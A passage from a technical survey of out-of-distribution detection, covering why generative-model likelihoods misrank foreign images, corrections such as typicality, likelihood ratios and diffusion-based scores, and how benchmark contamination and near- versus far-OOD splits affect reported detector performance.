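The point of highest density in a high-dimensional distribution may almost never occur. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nearly every run has around 900 heads, because vastly more sequences have about that many.

The same thing happens with a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples, like the Gaussian feature vectors discussed earlier, have length close to √d. This is because the volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r^(d−1). For d = 3,072, the log-density at the centre is 1,536 nats higher than at distance √d, yet the probability of a sample falling near the centre is negligible.

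Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers occupy a similar place in a CIFAR-10 model, with a high density but almost no probability. This would explain why sampling from the model never produces a house number. They therefore flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, the test statistic is

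ε = | (1/M) · Σ −log p(x_m) − H |

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data, an estimate of the model's entropy. They set the threshold by drawing many batches of the same size from held-out training-type images and taking the 99th percentile of ε.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, and it falsely flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. Needing batches seriously limits the test, because a hospital or a car receives one image at a time, and ten consecutive inputs rarely all come from the same out-of-distribution source.

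Larger batches don't always help. When the out-of-distribution images came from CIFAR-100, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150. With a PixelCNN trained on images of clothes, it flagged 1% of batches of 25 letter images, no more than its false-alarm rate on clothes. In that case, and for a Glow trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR images, the likelihoods of the two datasets had nearly the same distribution, so no one-sided or two-sided threshold on the likelihood could separate them.

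### Entropy and complexity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the paradox with a standard identity. If foreign data come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P_θ is

average of log p_θ(x) = −KL(Q‖P_θ) − H(Q)

A model's average log-likelihood on foreign data Q is −H(Q) minus the KL divergence of Q from the model. The divergence measures how badly the model fits the foreign data, and a detector should respond to it. The entropy H(Q) measures how varied the foreign data are and doesn't depend on the model. If the model fits the training distribution P perfectly, its average log-likelihood on training data is −H(P). Foreign data therefore score higher on average than training data whenever their divergence from the model is smaller than the entropy difference H(P) − H(Q).

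The Gaussian example fits this exactly. Data with a variance of 0.25 have an entropy 0.693 nats per dimension lower than the training data, and their divergence from the training data is only 0.318 nats per dimension. Subtracting the divergence from the entropy gap gives the 0.375 nats found above. Low variance is one way for data to have low entropy, and flat colours and simple digits are others.

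Kim and Yoon tested the idea by adding random noise to the house-number images and leaving the CIFAR-10 images unchanged. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01, or two to three brightness levels out of 256, was enough to raise the AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to close to 100%. This wouldn't work in a real detector, because adding noise only to the out-of-distribution images requires already knowing which ones they are. But the experiment shows how strongly the likelihood depends on detail that a person would hardly notice.

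Entropy alone doesn't determine the outcome. Glow trained on clothes gives digits higher likelihoods, while ResFlow had an AUROC of 88% on the same pair in Kim and Yoon's tests. Each dataset's entropy is the same for both models, so the models must fit the data differently, unless resizing the images to 32 × 32 pixels matters more than expected. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem themselves point out that if the training distribution could never produce a digit, a perfect model would give digits a density of zero. Real models give them a positive density, so poor fit is probably part of the problem.

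### Local pixel statistics and local dimension

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause in the flows themselves. Their 2020 study found, in Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's summary, that flows learn generic image features that dominate the likelihood. Glow is built from coupling layers, which leave half of the values unchanged and use them to scale and shift the other half. A layer can do this well by exploiting the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which is also present in images of house numbers.

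Glow's likelihood partly supports this. Nalisnick and colleagues split it into its two terms and found that the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10, as it should be. The volume term, which comes from the scaling, was higher by a larger amount, so house numbers got the higher total likelihood. But they still did in a Glow without input-dependent scaling, so the scaling can't be the only cause. Kirichenko and colleagues improved detection by changing which pixels each layer uses to predict the others.

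Local statistics can also reveal foreign images if one uses them differently. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts each pixel value from earlier ones. On training images its errors are uncorrelated. On foreign images some correlation tends to remain, and they measured it with

Q = d · Σ_l ρ_l²

where ρ_l is the correlation between errors l steps apart and d is the number of pixel values. This simple test had an AUROC of 95% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, where the likelihood from the same linear model had 2%. It did worse on celebrity faces, at 67%. So a good result against house numbers is weak evidence that a generative model represents what an image shows.

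*OOD Detection with Immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) describes a geometric explanation by Kamkari and colleagues (2024) of why likelihood can mislead. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a thin enough region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability. A density of 10,000 over an interval of length 0.000001 gives a probability of 1%, whereas a density of 1 over an interval of length 0.5 gives 50%. The local intrinsic dimension of a point is roughly the number of directions in which the data around it can vary, and a low value indicates a thin region.

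The detector accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. A CIFAR-10 model's detector would reject an image of a house number because its local dimension is too low. Like typicality tests, this method distinguishes density from probability, but it works on single images because it examines the region around each one.

### Why a perfect density is not enough

Most of these explanations leave open the hope that a better model would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it would not, because density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. If an invertible function f turns x into z = f(x), then in one dimension

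p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Since f is invertible, it loses no information about the input.

Suppose data between 0 and 1 has density p(x) = 2x. The density is 1.8 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.1, so a density-based detector would score 0.1 as more anomalous. The same data can be described by z = f(x) = x², which is the probability of drawing a value below x. The two points become 0.81 and 0.01, but the density of z is p(x)/f′(x) = 2x/2x = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so the detector gives both points the same score. The typicality test fails too, because every point has the same log density as the average.

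This works for any one-dimensional density without gaps, using the cumulative distribution function as f. Le Lan and Dinh extend it to many dimensions and then go further. For nearly any desired score s(x), they construct coordinates in which the density of each point is s(x). In one dimension, the construction is

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt

Suppose an invertible change of coordinates f has slope p(x)/s(x) at x, where p is the density of the data and s is a positive function we choose. The density at f(x) is then p(x) divided by that slope, which is s(x). One could choose s to be high for the anomalies and low for everything else. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can provably exchange the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. So even an agreement to use only coordinates in which the data look Gaussian wouldn't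 settle which points are anomalous.

Density can mislead in ordinary pixel coordinates as well as in contrived ones, because pixel values are the product of sensors, colour processing and resizing, none of which was designed for anomaly detection. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the rest are shades of black. The whites occupy a thousandth of the volume of the blacks in colour space, so both have about the same density, even though a person would notice the white pixels at once.

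A second, stronger objection is that the proofs assume the training distribution has positive density everywhere. A region with zero density has zero density in any coordinates, so if CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number, a perfect model would detect every one. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere, and that we can't assume in general that anomalies have zero density. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the failures on real images come from the choice of coordinates. For house numbers, a poorly fitted model seems at least as plausible an explanation.

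If one knew the density q(x) of the foreign data, the best possible score would be q(x)/p(x). Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that a low p(x) gives the best possible AUROC if q is constant, meaning that foreign inputs are spread evenly over the space. Anyone who thresholds pixel density is therefore in effect assuming that foreign images look like random noise, which is false for images of house numbers. Unlike a single density, the ratio is the same in all coordinates, because the factor |f′(x)| appears in both densities and cancels.

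### Corrected likelihoods

Likelihood-ratio detectors replace the constant with a reference density r(x):

S(x) = log r(x) − log p(x)

Proposals differ mainly in what they use as r. In 2019, Ren, Liu and colleagues trained a second model on randomly perturbed training images, so that it would learn the background more than the content. Schirrmeister and colleagues used a model trained on a huge collection of general images. Serrà and colleagues used an ordinary image compressor such as PNG, which amounts to a correction for complexity. If L(x) is the length of the compressed file in bits, the score becomes

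S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

If PNG compresses a CIFAR-10 image to 6 bits per dimension and a house number to 4, the scores with Glow's likelihoods are 3.46 − 6 = −2.54 and 2.39 − 4 = −1.61. The house number now correctly has the higher score.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show why this can work. The entropy of the foreign data appears in the averages of both log p and log r, so it cancels, and two divergences remain:

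average score of foreign data = KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖R)

The second divergence can cause problems when the reference R fits the foreign data badly, because their score then falls and they look familiar. For example, a reference trained on perturbed digits may model clothes even worse than the original model does.

Kim and Yoon compared several corrections on ten pairs of datasets, all with ResFlow. The table shows AUROCs for five pairs, with the training data named first. In the last row, the score is the similarity between an image and its closest training image, computed from the features of a classifier pretrained on ImageNet.

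| Score | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / faces | Faces / house numbers | Faces / CIFAR-10 | Digits / clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6% | 63.5% | 1.6% | 58.2% | 97.9% |
| Complexity correction | 79.4% | 62.5% | 80.0% | 57.4% | 34.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1% | 70.2% | 44.6% | 18.3% | 8.7% |
| Typicality | 88.7% | 36.3% | 94.9% | 60.8% | 96.9% |
| Similarity only | 99.5% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

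Every correction helps against house numbers but makes at least one other pair worse. The likelihood ratio fails almost completely on digits against clothes, a pair the plain likelihood handles easily. The results also depend on the generative model. On faces against CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues got 99% from the complexity correction with PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, but 57.4% with ResFlow. With PixelSNAIL, another autoregressive model, they got only 39% when the training images came from TinyImageNet and the out-of-distribution images from CIFAR-10.

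Kim and Yoon's method adds random noise to every image before computing its likelihood, with more noise for images that are less similar to the training set. Its AUROC was at least 92% on all ten pairs, but they acknowledge that the similarity score alone did about as well. The method also worked equally well when they fed the flow only the noise and left out the image. They take this as evidence that entropy rather than content drives the likelihood. But without the image, the detector's only information about it is the similarity score, so this version is an indirect nearest-neighbour detector.

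To test whether the flow could add anything, they replaced the real similarities with simulated ones that had an AUROC of about 76%. Combining these with a flow trained on house numbers raised the AUROC to between 78% and 82%. But the plain likelihood from the same kind of flow has an AUROC above 99% on all three dataset pairs they used, so adding the noisy similarities apparently made detection worse.

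### When a better density model detects worse

A classifier's features may be better coordinates for a density than pixels are. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model to estimate the density of features from ResNet-18 classifiers. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data, and with some extra computation they also give a likelihood. For comparison, the researchers fitted a Gaussian that ignores correlations between features. The table gives AUROCs.

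| Training data | Foreign data | Diffusion density | Simple Gaussian | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near-OOD | 87.3% | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | far-OOD | 91.7% | 75.4% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | near-OOD | 52.2% | 70.9% | 81.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | far-OOD | 63.8% | 77.2% | 93.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the change of coordinates removes the paradox, and the more flexible density model does much better than the Gaussian. On ImageNet-200, the more flexible model is close to chance on near-OOD data and does worse than the Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. If so, the result is weak evidence about good density models, but it shows how easily a powerful one can fail without anyone noticing until it receives OOD data.

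Montazeran and Köthe offer more direct evidence that a better fit can hurt. They worked with Glow and a score based on gradients:

S_l(x) = log ‖∇_θ(l) log p(x)‖²

Here θ(l) denotes the weights of layer l. The idea is that training on a familiar input would barely change a trained model, while training on a foreign input would change its weights more. In tests of the score at several stages of training, models stopped early detected foreign images at least as well as fully trained ones in most cases, even though fully trained models fit the data more closely and generate better pictures.

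The effect depended on the training images. When they were varied, as in ImageNet, the gap between ID and OOD scores kept growing during training, but detection was already good before the gap grew. With simple images such as house numbers, the gap shrank and the scores began to overlap. Stopping early does not resolve the original paradox, however. Nalisnick and colleagues had tracked Glow's plain likelihood throughout training on CIFAR-10, and house numbers scored higher than CIFAR-10 images at every stage.

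### Diffusion models

Diffusion models also allow detection without a likelihood. The detector adds noise to an input, asks the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. With noise level t, random noise n and a denoiser D, the reconstruction score is

S(x) = average of ‖D(α_t x + β_t n, t) − x‖²

where α_t and β_t set the proportions of image and noise. A denoiser trained on faces should restore a face better than a house number.

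Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) show in *DUO* that this score can fail in much the same way as the likelihood. Even for an ideal denoiser, the difference between the average errors on foreign and training data has two parts. One is a mismatch term, which is never negative and is analogous to the KL divergence. The other is the difference in how hard the two kinds of data are to denoise. If the foreign data are much easier to denoise, this difference outweighs the mismatch term and the foreign data have the smaller average error.

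Suppose the training data consist of the values −1 and 1, equally often, and the foreign value is 0. With heavy noise, the noisy input carries little information about the original value, so a denoiser that minimizes expected squared error predicts a value close to 0. The squared error is then about 1 for training inputs and almost 0 for the foreign one, so the error wrongly marks the training inputs as more unusual. With very little noise, the denoiser restores −1 and 1 almost perfectly and moves the foreign input to one of them, for an error of about 1, so the error correctly marks the foreign input as more unusual.

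*DUO* adds a second measurement that still works at heavy noise in such cases. In the example, a noisy value near 0 could equally well have started as −1 or 1, so the uncertainty about the original is at its greatest there. For an ideal denoiser, this uncertainty is proportional to how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. The method therefore nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how the activations in one of the network's middle layers change, and adds up the three largest components of that change. It standardises both measurements on ID images and takes a weighted average:

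S(x) = γ · reconstruction + (1 − γ) · sensitivity

Javid and colleagues choose γ, the layer and the noise levels without any OOD images. To pick the layer, they test which one reacts most to rotated and flipped copies of the training images.

The comparison covered 13 detectors on the 12 ordered pairs of datasets from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and celebrity faces. The table shows five of them. DDPM-OOD uses reconstruction errors over a range of noise levels. DiffPath uses the speed and curvature of the path between an image and pure noise. EigenScore estimates the denoiser's uncertainty from its output.

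| Detector | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / faces | House numbers / faces | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 54.5% | 55.8% | 48.4% | 63.6% | 58.4% |
| DDPM-OOD | 94.4% | 61.8% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 81.7% |
| DiffPath | 72.9% | 55.4% | 88.7% | 32.8% | 78.4% |
| EigenScore | 81.0% | 88.0% | 42.7% | 99.4% | 83.8% |
| *DUO* | 98.6% | 87.6% | 54.4% | 99.6% | 89.7% |

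Reconstruction is a large improvement on likelihood, and *DUO* is better still on average, but failures remain. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, *DUO* is barely better than chance at detecting celebrity faces, which people can easily tell apart from CIFAR-100 images. DiffPath does well on that pair, but when house numbers are the training data, it scores faces as more in-distribution than house numbers.

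Without using class labels, *DUO* comes close on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 to the 89.7% that Järve and colleagues list for nearest neighbours on a classifier's features. It takes 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, much less than some earlier diffusion-based detectors such as EigenScore, which takes 9.48 seconds, and LMD, which takes over three minutes. DiffPath takes about as long as *DUO*, and GEPC, also diffusion-based, takes about half as long, but both have a lower average AUROC. *DUO* runs its network 197 times per image, whereas a classifier produces both its answer and the features for a detector in one run.

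## How detection falls as foreign data gets closer to the training data

Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods for OpenOOD v1.5, the broadest comparison of detectors on near-OOD and far-OOD data. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD datasets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

For ImageNet, the near-OOD group contains SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other classes of ImageNet-21k, and NINCO, a smaller collection that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) introduced in *In or Out?*. The far-OOD group contains iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied photographs). Part of the gap in detection performance between the groups exists because the datasets were grouped by measured difficulty. The grouping has also changed over time. *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, did not classify iNaturalist or OpenImage-O as far-OOD.

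The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 86.4% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 93.0% |
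| ViM | 72.1% | 92.7% | 88.7% | 93.5% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 75.3% | 78.5% |

On ImageNet, every method scores 9 to 21 points lower on near-OOD data than on far-OOD data. Replacing the softmax baseline with ASH adds 10.5 points on far-OOD data but only 2.2 on near-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is partly because researchers designed and tested most methods on far-OOD datasets.

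The rankings change with the training data. ASH is the best method in the table on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, where it is almost 13 points below the softmax baseline on near-OOD data. On near-OOD data, the nearest-neighbour method is the best for CIFAR-10 and the worst for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was consistently best.

Near-OOD data isn't always harder to detect than far-OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC 2.5 points higher on near-OOD data. Energy also did slightly better on near-OOD data (80.9% against 79.8%), while relative Mahalanobis did better on far-OOD data (82.9% against 80.2%). Near-OOD data can be easier to detect because a classifier's confidence doesn't have to fall steadily as images become less like the training data.

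Images very unlike the training data can even be the hardest to detect. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images with four grades of foreign data, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 78.3% on near-OOD images, 85.1% on far-OOD images and 69.4% on "extreme" ones, though the last figure varied widely. But the AUROC of another method, ATS, rose from 76.4% on near-OOD images to 99.8% on extreme ones. The Mahalanobis detector also does badly on plain images. On one ConvNeXt network, it accepted every black, white or grey image that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried.

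### Measuring the distance

Researchers can group datasets by their measured distance from the training data instead of by meaning or difficulty. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) did this in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, using several distances computed from CLIP's image and text vectors to form near, middle and far groups. A dataset of house numbers fell in the middle group when the training data was one of the CIFAR datasets, but in the far group when it was TinyImageNet.

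The best kind of detector depended on how far the foreign data was from the training data. On VGG-13, a convolutional network, energy and the maximum logit most consistently performed best in the near group. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive in the middle and far groups. On a fine-tuned vision transformer, the best scores in those two groups were mostly ones that fit a subspace to the training features and measure the error when it is used to reconstruct an input's features.

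Dividing the foreign data into only two groups hid some differences between detectors. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight detectors were statistically tied for best on far-OOD data when there were two groups. With three groups, one detector was best in the middle group and two others were best in the far group. A team could use this to choose a detector if it knew roughly how foreign its inputs would be, but teams rarely know that in advance.

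In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) divided their foreign images into 100 subsets by each image's distance from the closest ImageNet image, using features from a network trained without ImageNet. AUROC tended to rise with this distance, and the trend seemed stronger for energy, ViM and ReAct than for the softmax baseline.

Datasets labelled far-OOD can be close to the training data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examined four datasets long used as far-OOD data for ImageNet. It used CLIP's image vectors to measure how similar each image was to its closest match among 25,000 ImageNet images. A threshold that accepted 95% of held-out ImageNet images also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposedly far images. These rates may reflect the similarity measure as much as the datasets, since other detectors easily separate some of the datasets from ImageNet. Still,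 the result shows that an image from a different source can look very much like a training image.

### Familiar objects in foreign test sets

Some images in OOD test sets contain objects from the training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet, leaving out unclear cases. The table gives the share with a visible object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

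| Test set | Images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has one called "hay". In other cases, an image happens to contain an object from an ImageNet class, as when a picture in the "striped" class of Textures shows a zebra.

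These images can lower the better network's score. One shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which belong to one. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence for the detector to accept the image, which the benchmark counted as an error. A ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector rejected the image, which counted as a success.

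After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with ImageNet objects from their sample of Species, a vision transformer's FPR@95 fell by 25.6 points with the softmax baseline and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis detector. So the contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

SSB-hard is half of OpenOOD v1.5's near-OOD group for ImageNet. A detector that ranked every truly foreign image in SSB-hard correctly, but treated the other 41.6% like ordinary ImageNet images, would have an AUROC of only 58.4% + 41.6%/2 = 79.2%. The test data therefore partly explains the low near-OOD results in the first table.

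A detector can also score higher than that by rejecting images that contain ImageNet objects. Rozumnyi and colleagues report an AUROC of 92.7% on SSB-hard for ViM with EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. If Bitterwolf and colleagues' estimate of the contamination is right, ViM must have ranked the contaminated images as more foreign than ordinary ImageNet images at least 82% of the time. Whether that is a fault depends on what the detector is used for. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as in-distribution if an ImageNet object is visible anywhere in it, but someone who photographs a flying fox near an orange probably doesn't want the image classified as "orange".

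NINCO avoids the problem because its creators checked all 5,879 images by hand and removed any with even a partly visible ImageNet object. The images are sorted into 64 classes, so per-class results can reveal failures that an average would hide. With a pretrained vision transformer and the Mahalanobis detector, their best combination, FPR@95 was 98% for Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often took for sea lions, and 84% for donuts, which it took for bagels. The network could have told the fur seals from sea lions, since a version trained on ImageNet-21k, which has a fur seal class, identified 92% of the fur seals correctly.

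Foreign test sets can also overlap directly with the in-distribution data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* found the same photograph of an igloo in both Places and ImageNet's validation set. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces an AUROC of 32.6% on a set of documents to a mistake in the test, where the model had been trained on the "foreign" class. An audit of 24 standard pairs of datasets found no sign of this mistake in how they were built, so the risk is mainly to people who make their own near-OOD tests by splitting a dataset.

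### Artefacts and tuning

Other flaws make detection look too easy. Early papers used resized versions of TinyImageNet and the scene dataset LSUN that contain obvious artefacts. A detector can flag these images from the artefacts alone, so Zhang and colleagues excluded both datasets.

As in the ODIN experiments, many early researchers chose their settings on the same foreign datasets they used for testing. Zhang and colleagues instead tuned on separate foreign images whose classes don't appear in the test data. They also corrected a flaw in the first OpenOOD, whose training outliers shared classes with the test data. For ImageNet, however, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far-OOD test sets. Tuned methods may therefore have a small advantage on far-OOD data, even though the classes differ.

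### New content or new appearance

Most foreign datasets differ from the training data in both content and appearance. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to separate the two. It contains 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21k, which was collected the same way as ImageNet, so the images differ from the training data mainly in what they show. The researchers spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can distinguish from ImageNet's own, which ruled out pairs as similar as viola and violin.

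On this dataset, most of the progress since the softmax baseline disappears. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks.

| Method | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% |

ASH-B is 5.5 points better than the baseline on OpenImage-O but slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD. Much of its advantage on OpenImage-O probably came from differences in how the images were collected.

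Several other tests support this. At the same distance from the training data, energy, ViM and ReAct detected images from ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in unusual styles, more easily than images of new classes. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged and its confidence at 98%. ViM rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images before the zoom, but only 61.6% afterwards. Even on untrained networks with random weights, detectors tended to flag blurred images as foreign and accept noisy ones as familiar.

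This sensitivity matters most in full-spectrum tests. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected ImageNet images to the ID side, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most methods. The softmax baseline fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which trains the classifier on groups of related classes, fell least, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

The results are worse still when all the ID images look different from the training images. With sketches of ImageNet classes as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the foreign data, every detector that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested had an AUROC below 50%, so it usually rated a sketch of a familiar object as more foreign than a photograph of a new one. The softmax baseline scored 46.4% and nearest neighbours scored 26.3%.

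Image-text models also have this problem. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that changes in appearance moved the scores of some familiar images closer to those of foreign ones. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar test in which the energy score had an AUROC of 59.4% and MCM, the softmax score for CLIP, had 66.3%. The paper's method, which checks an object's parts and how they fit together, reached 80.1%, but the full version processes only about one image per second, compared with 89 for MCM.

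Zhang and colleagues regard these false alarms as a defect. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues instead that changes in appearance can make a network unreliable and that a detector should catch them. Zhang and colleagues' own results give this view some support. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly but only 54.4% of the images on the ID side of the full-spectrum test. Many of the alarms would therefore have stopped a wrong answer, although they count as mistakes in the benchmark.

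### Foreign images inside ImageNet

Fi-ImageNet-1k, which Rozumnyi and colleagues published in September 2026, takes its foreign images from ImageNet's own validation set. This avoids most differences in style, because the images were collected the same way as the familiar ones. An earlier relabelling of the 50,000 validation images had left 2,597 without any ImageNet class, because the annotators were uncertain or thought no class fitted.

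Two annotators examined each of these images independently. They had a language model's description, the results of a reverse image search, the original label and lists of similar ImageNet classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they kept a verdict only if all three agreed. Of the images, 962 showed an ImageNet class, and the annotators set aside 980 as ambiguous. The remaining 655 show something from 522 other classes. One of these images shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but its ImageNet label is electric ray.

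This also means that at least 1.3% of the images that other ImageNet benchmarks treat as familiar are foreign, so a detector that correctly rejects one of them loses points.

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the new dataset with older ones on EVA02-L, taking the best of 21 detectors for each dataset and measure.

| Test set | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 98.8% |
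| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

By AUROC, ImageNet-1K-OOD is slightly harder than Fi-ImageNet-1k, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 32.1% of the images they sampled from it. The best supervised result on Fi-ImageNet-1k was an FPR@95 of 64.4%, from a classifier on top of the 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3. A ResNet-50 had an FPR@95 of 80.2%. The dataset has only 655 images, so the sampling error is up to about four points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between it and the other datasets.

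Image-text models did worse when they had only the names of the ImageNet classes, with a best FPR@95 of 71.8%. Adding negative names from WordNet lowered this to 68.9%. The researchers then asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class. The resulting list of about 19,600 names gave an FPR@95 of 51.3%. Combining the two lists gave 51.2%, and no other usable configuration did better.

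With the correct names of the 522 foreign classes instead, FPR@95 fell to 6.0%. The model can therefore distinguish most of these images from the ImageNet classes when it is given the right names. Nobody knows those names in advance, and a list of only correct names is unusually favourable, so 6.0% is a best case rather than a realistic result.

The images are also an unusually hard sample, because each got into ImageNet after human checkers accepted it as an example of the wrong class. Foreign inputs that have fooled people probably make up a small part of what most classifiers receive.

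### Detectors outside image classification

All these results concern image classifiers. The benchmark *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, November 2026) tested 15 post-hoc detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, such as the refractive index. These networks represent a material as a graph of atoms and output a number, so they have no classes or softmax. The detectors used only the networks' features.

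To create a shift, the researchers divided the materials by composition or crystal structure, for example into oxides and everything else. They trained each network on the larger group and treated the smaller one as foreign. Five prediction tasks, four network designs and 15 ways of dividing the materials gave 264 settings with enough data.

Every detector had a median AUROC within one point of 50%. The detector with the highest mean, 53.1%, uses the cosine similarity to the closest training material. It exceeded 55% in only 13.5% of the settings.

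To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the same features, with labels showing which materials were foreign. For refractive index and shear modulus (a measure of stiffness), the classifier averaged an AUROC of 60% and came close to 100% in some settings, so the features sometimes contained information that the detectors missed. For the other three tasks, it performed at chance, and no detector using those features could be expected to do much better.

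The benchmark may make the practical problem look somewhat worse than it is. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's predictions were no less accurate on the foreign materials, so there was little reason to flag them. In the other 153, the cosine detector did better when the errors grew more. But discarding the materials that a detector scored as most unusual achieved at most 37% of the possible improvement over discarding at random. Yu and colleagues did not test ensembles or methods that change the training, which might do better.

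### From test sets to ordinary use

A benchmark gives each foreign dataset a fixed weight, but the mix in ordinary use is usually unknown. Suppose a detector accepts 5% of far-OOD inputs and 65% of near-OOD inputs. It accepts 11% of foreign inputs overall if nine in ten are far-OOD, but 59% if nine in ten are near-OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the results for every foreign class, so that readers can look up the kinds of input they expect.

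A score that detects new classes better may not reduce wrong answers either. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky repeated their ImageNet-OOD test, this time also counting misclassified ImageNet images as inputs to flag. The maximum logit had been slightly ahead of the softmax baseline in the original test, but now its AUROC was 84.1% and the baseline's was 86.9%. The two methods had ranked the foreign images almost identically. The maximum logit's earlier lead came from scoring misclassified ImageNet images as more familiar than the baseline did.

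## What a classifier's features leave out

A detector can fail on near-OOD data because its scoring rule is poor, or because the network's features lack the information that distinguishes the OOD images. A better rule would fix only the first problem. Li and colleagues, in the extended version of a 2025 position paper, argue that the second is inherent in using a classifier as a detector.

### The argument

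The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart, so the classifier need not learn anything else about its inputs.
2. A foreign input may differ from the training data only in ways that the classifier never learned to measure.
3. A detector built on the classifier has access only to the features and logits. A feature distance measures how unusual the features are, and the softmax measures how sure the classifier is about which of its own classes to pick.
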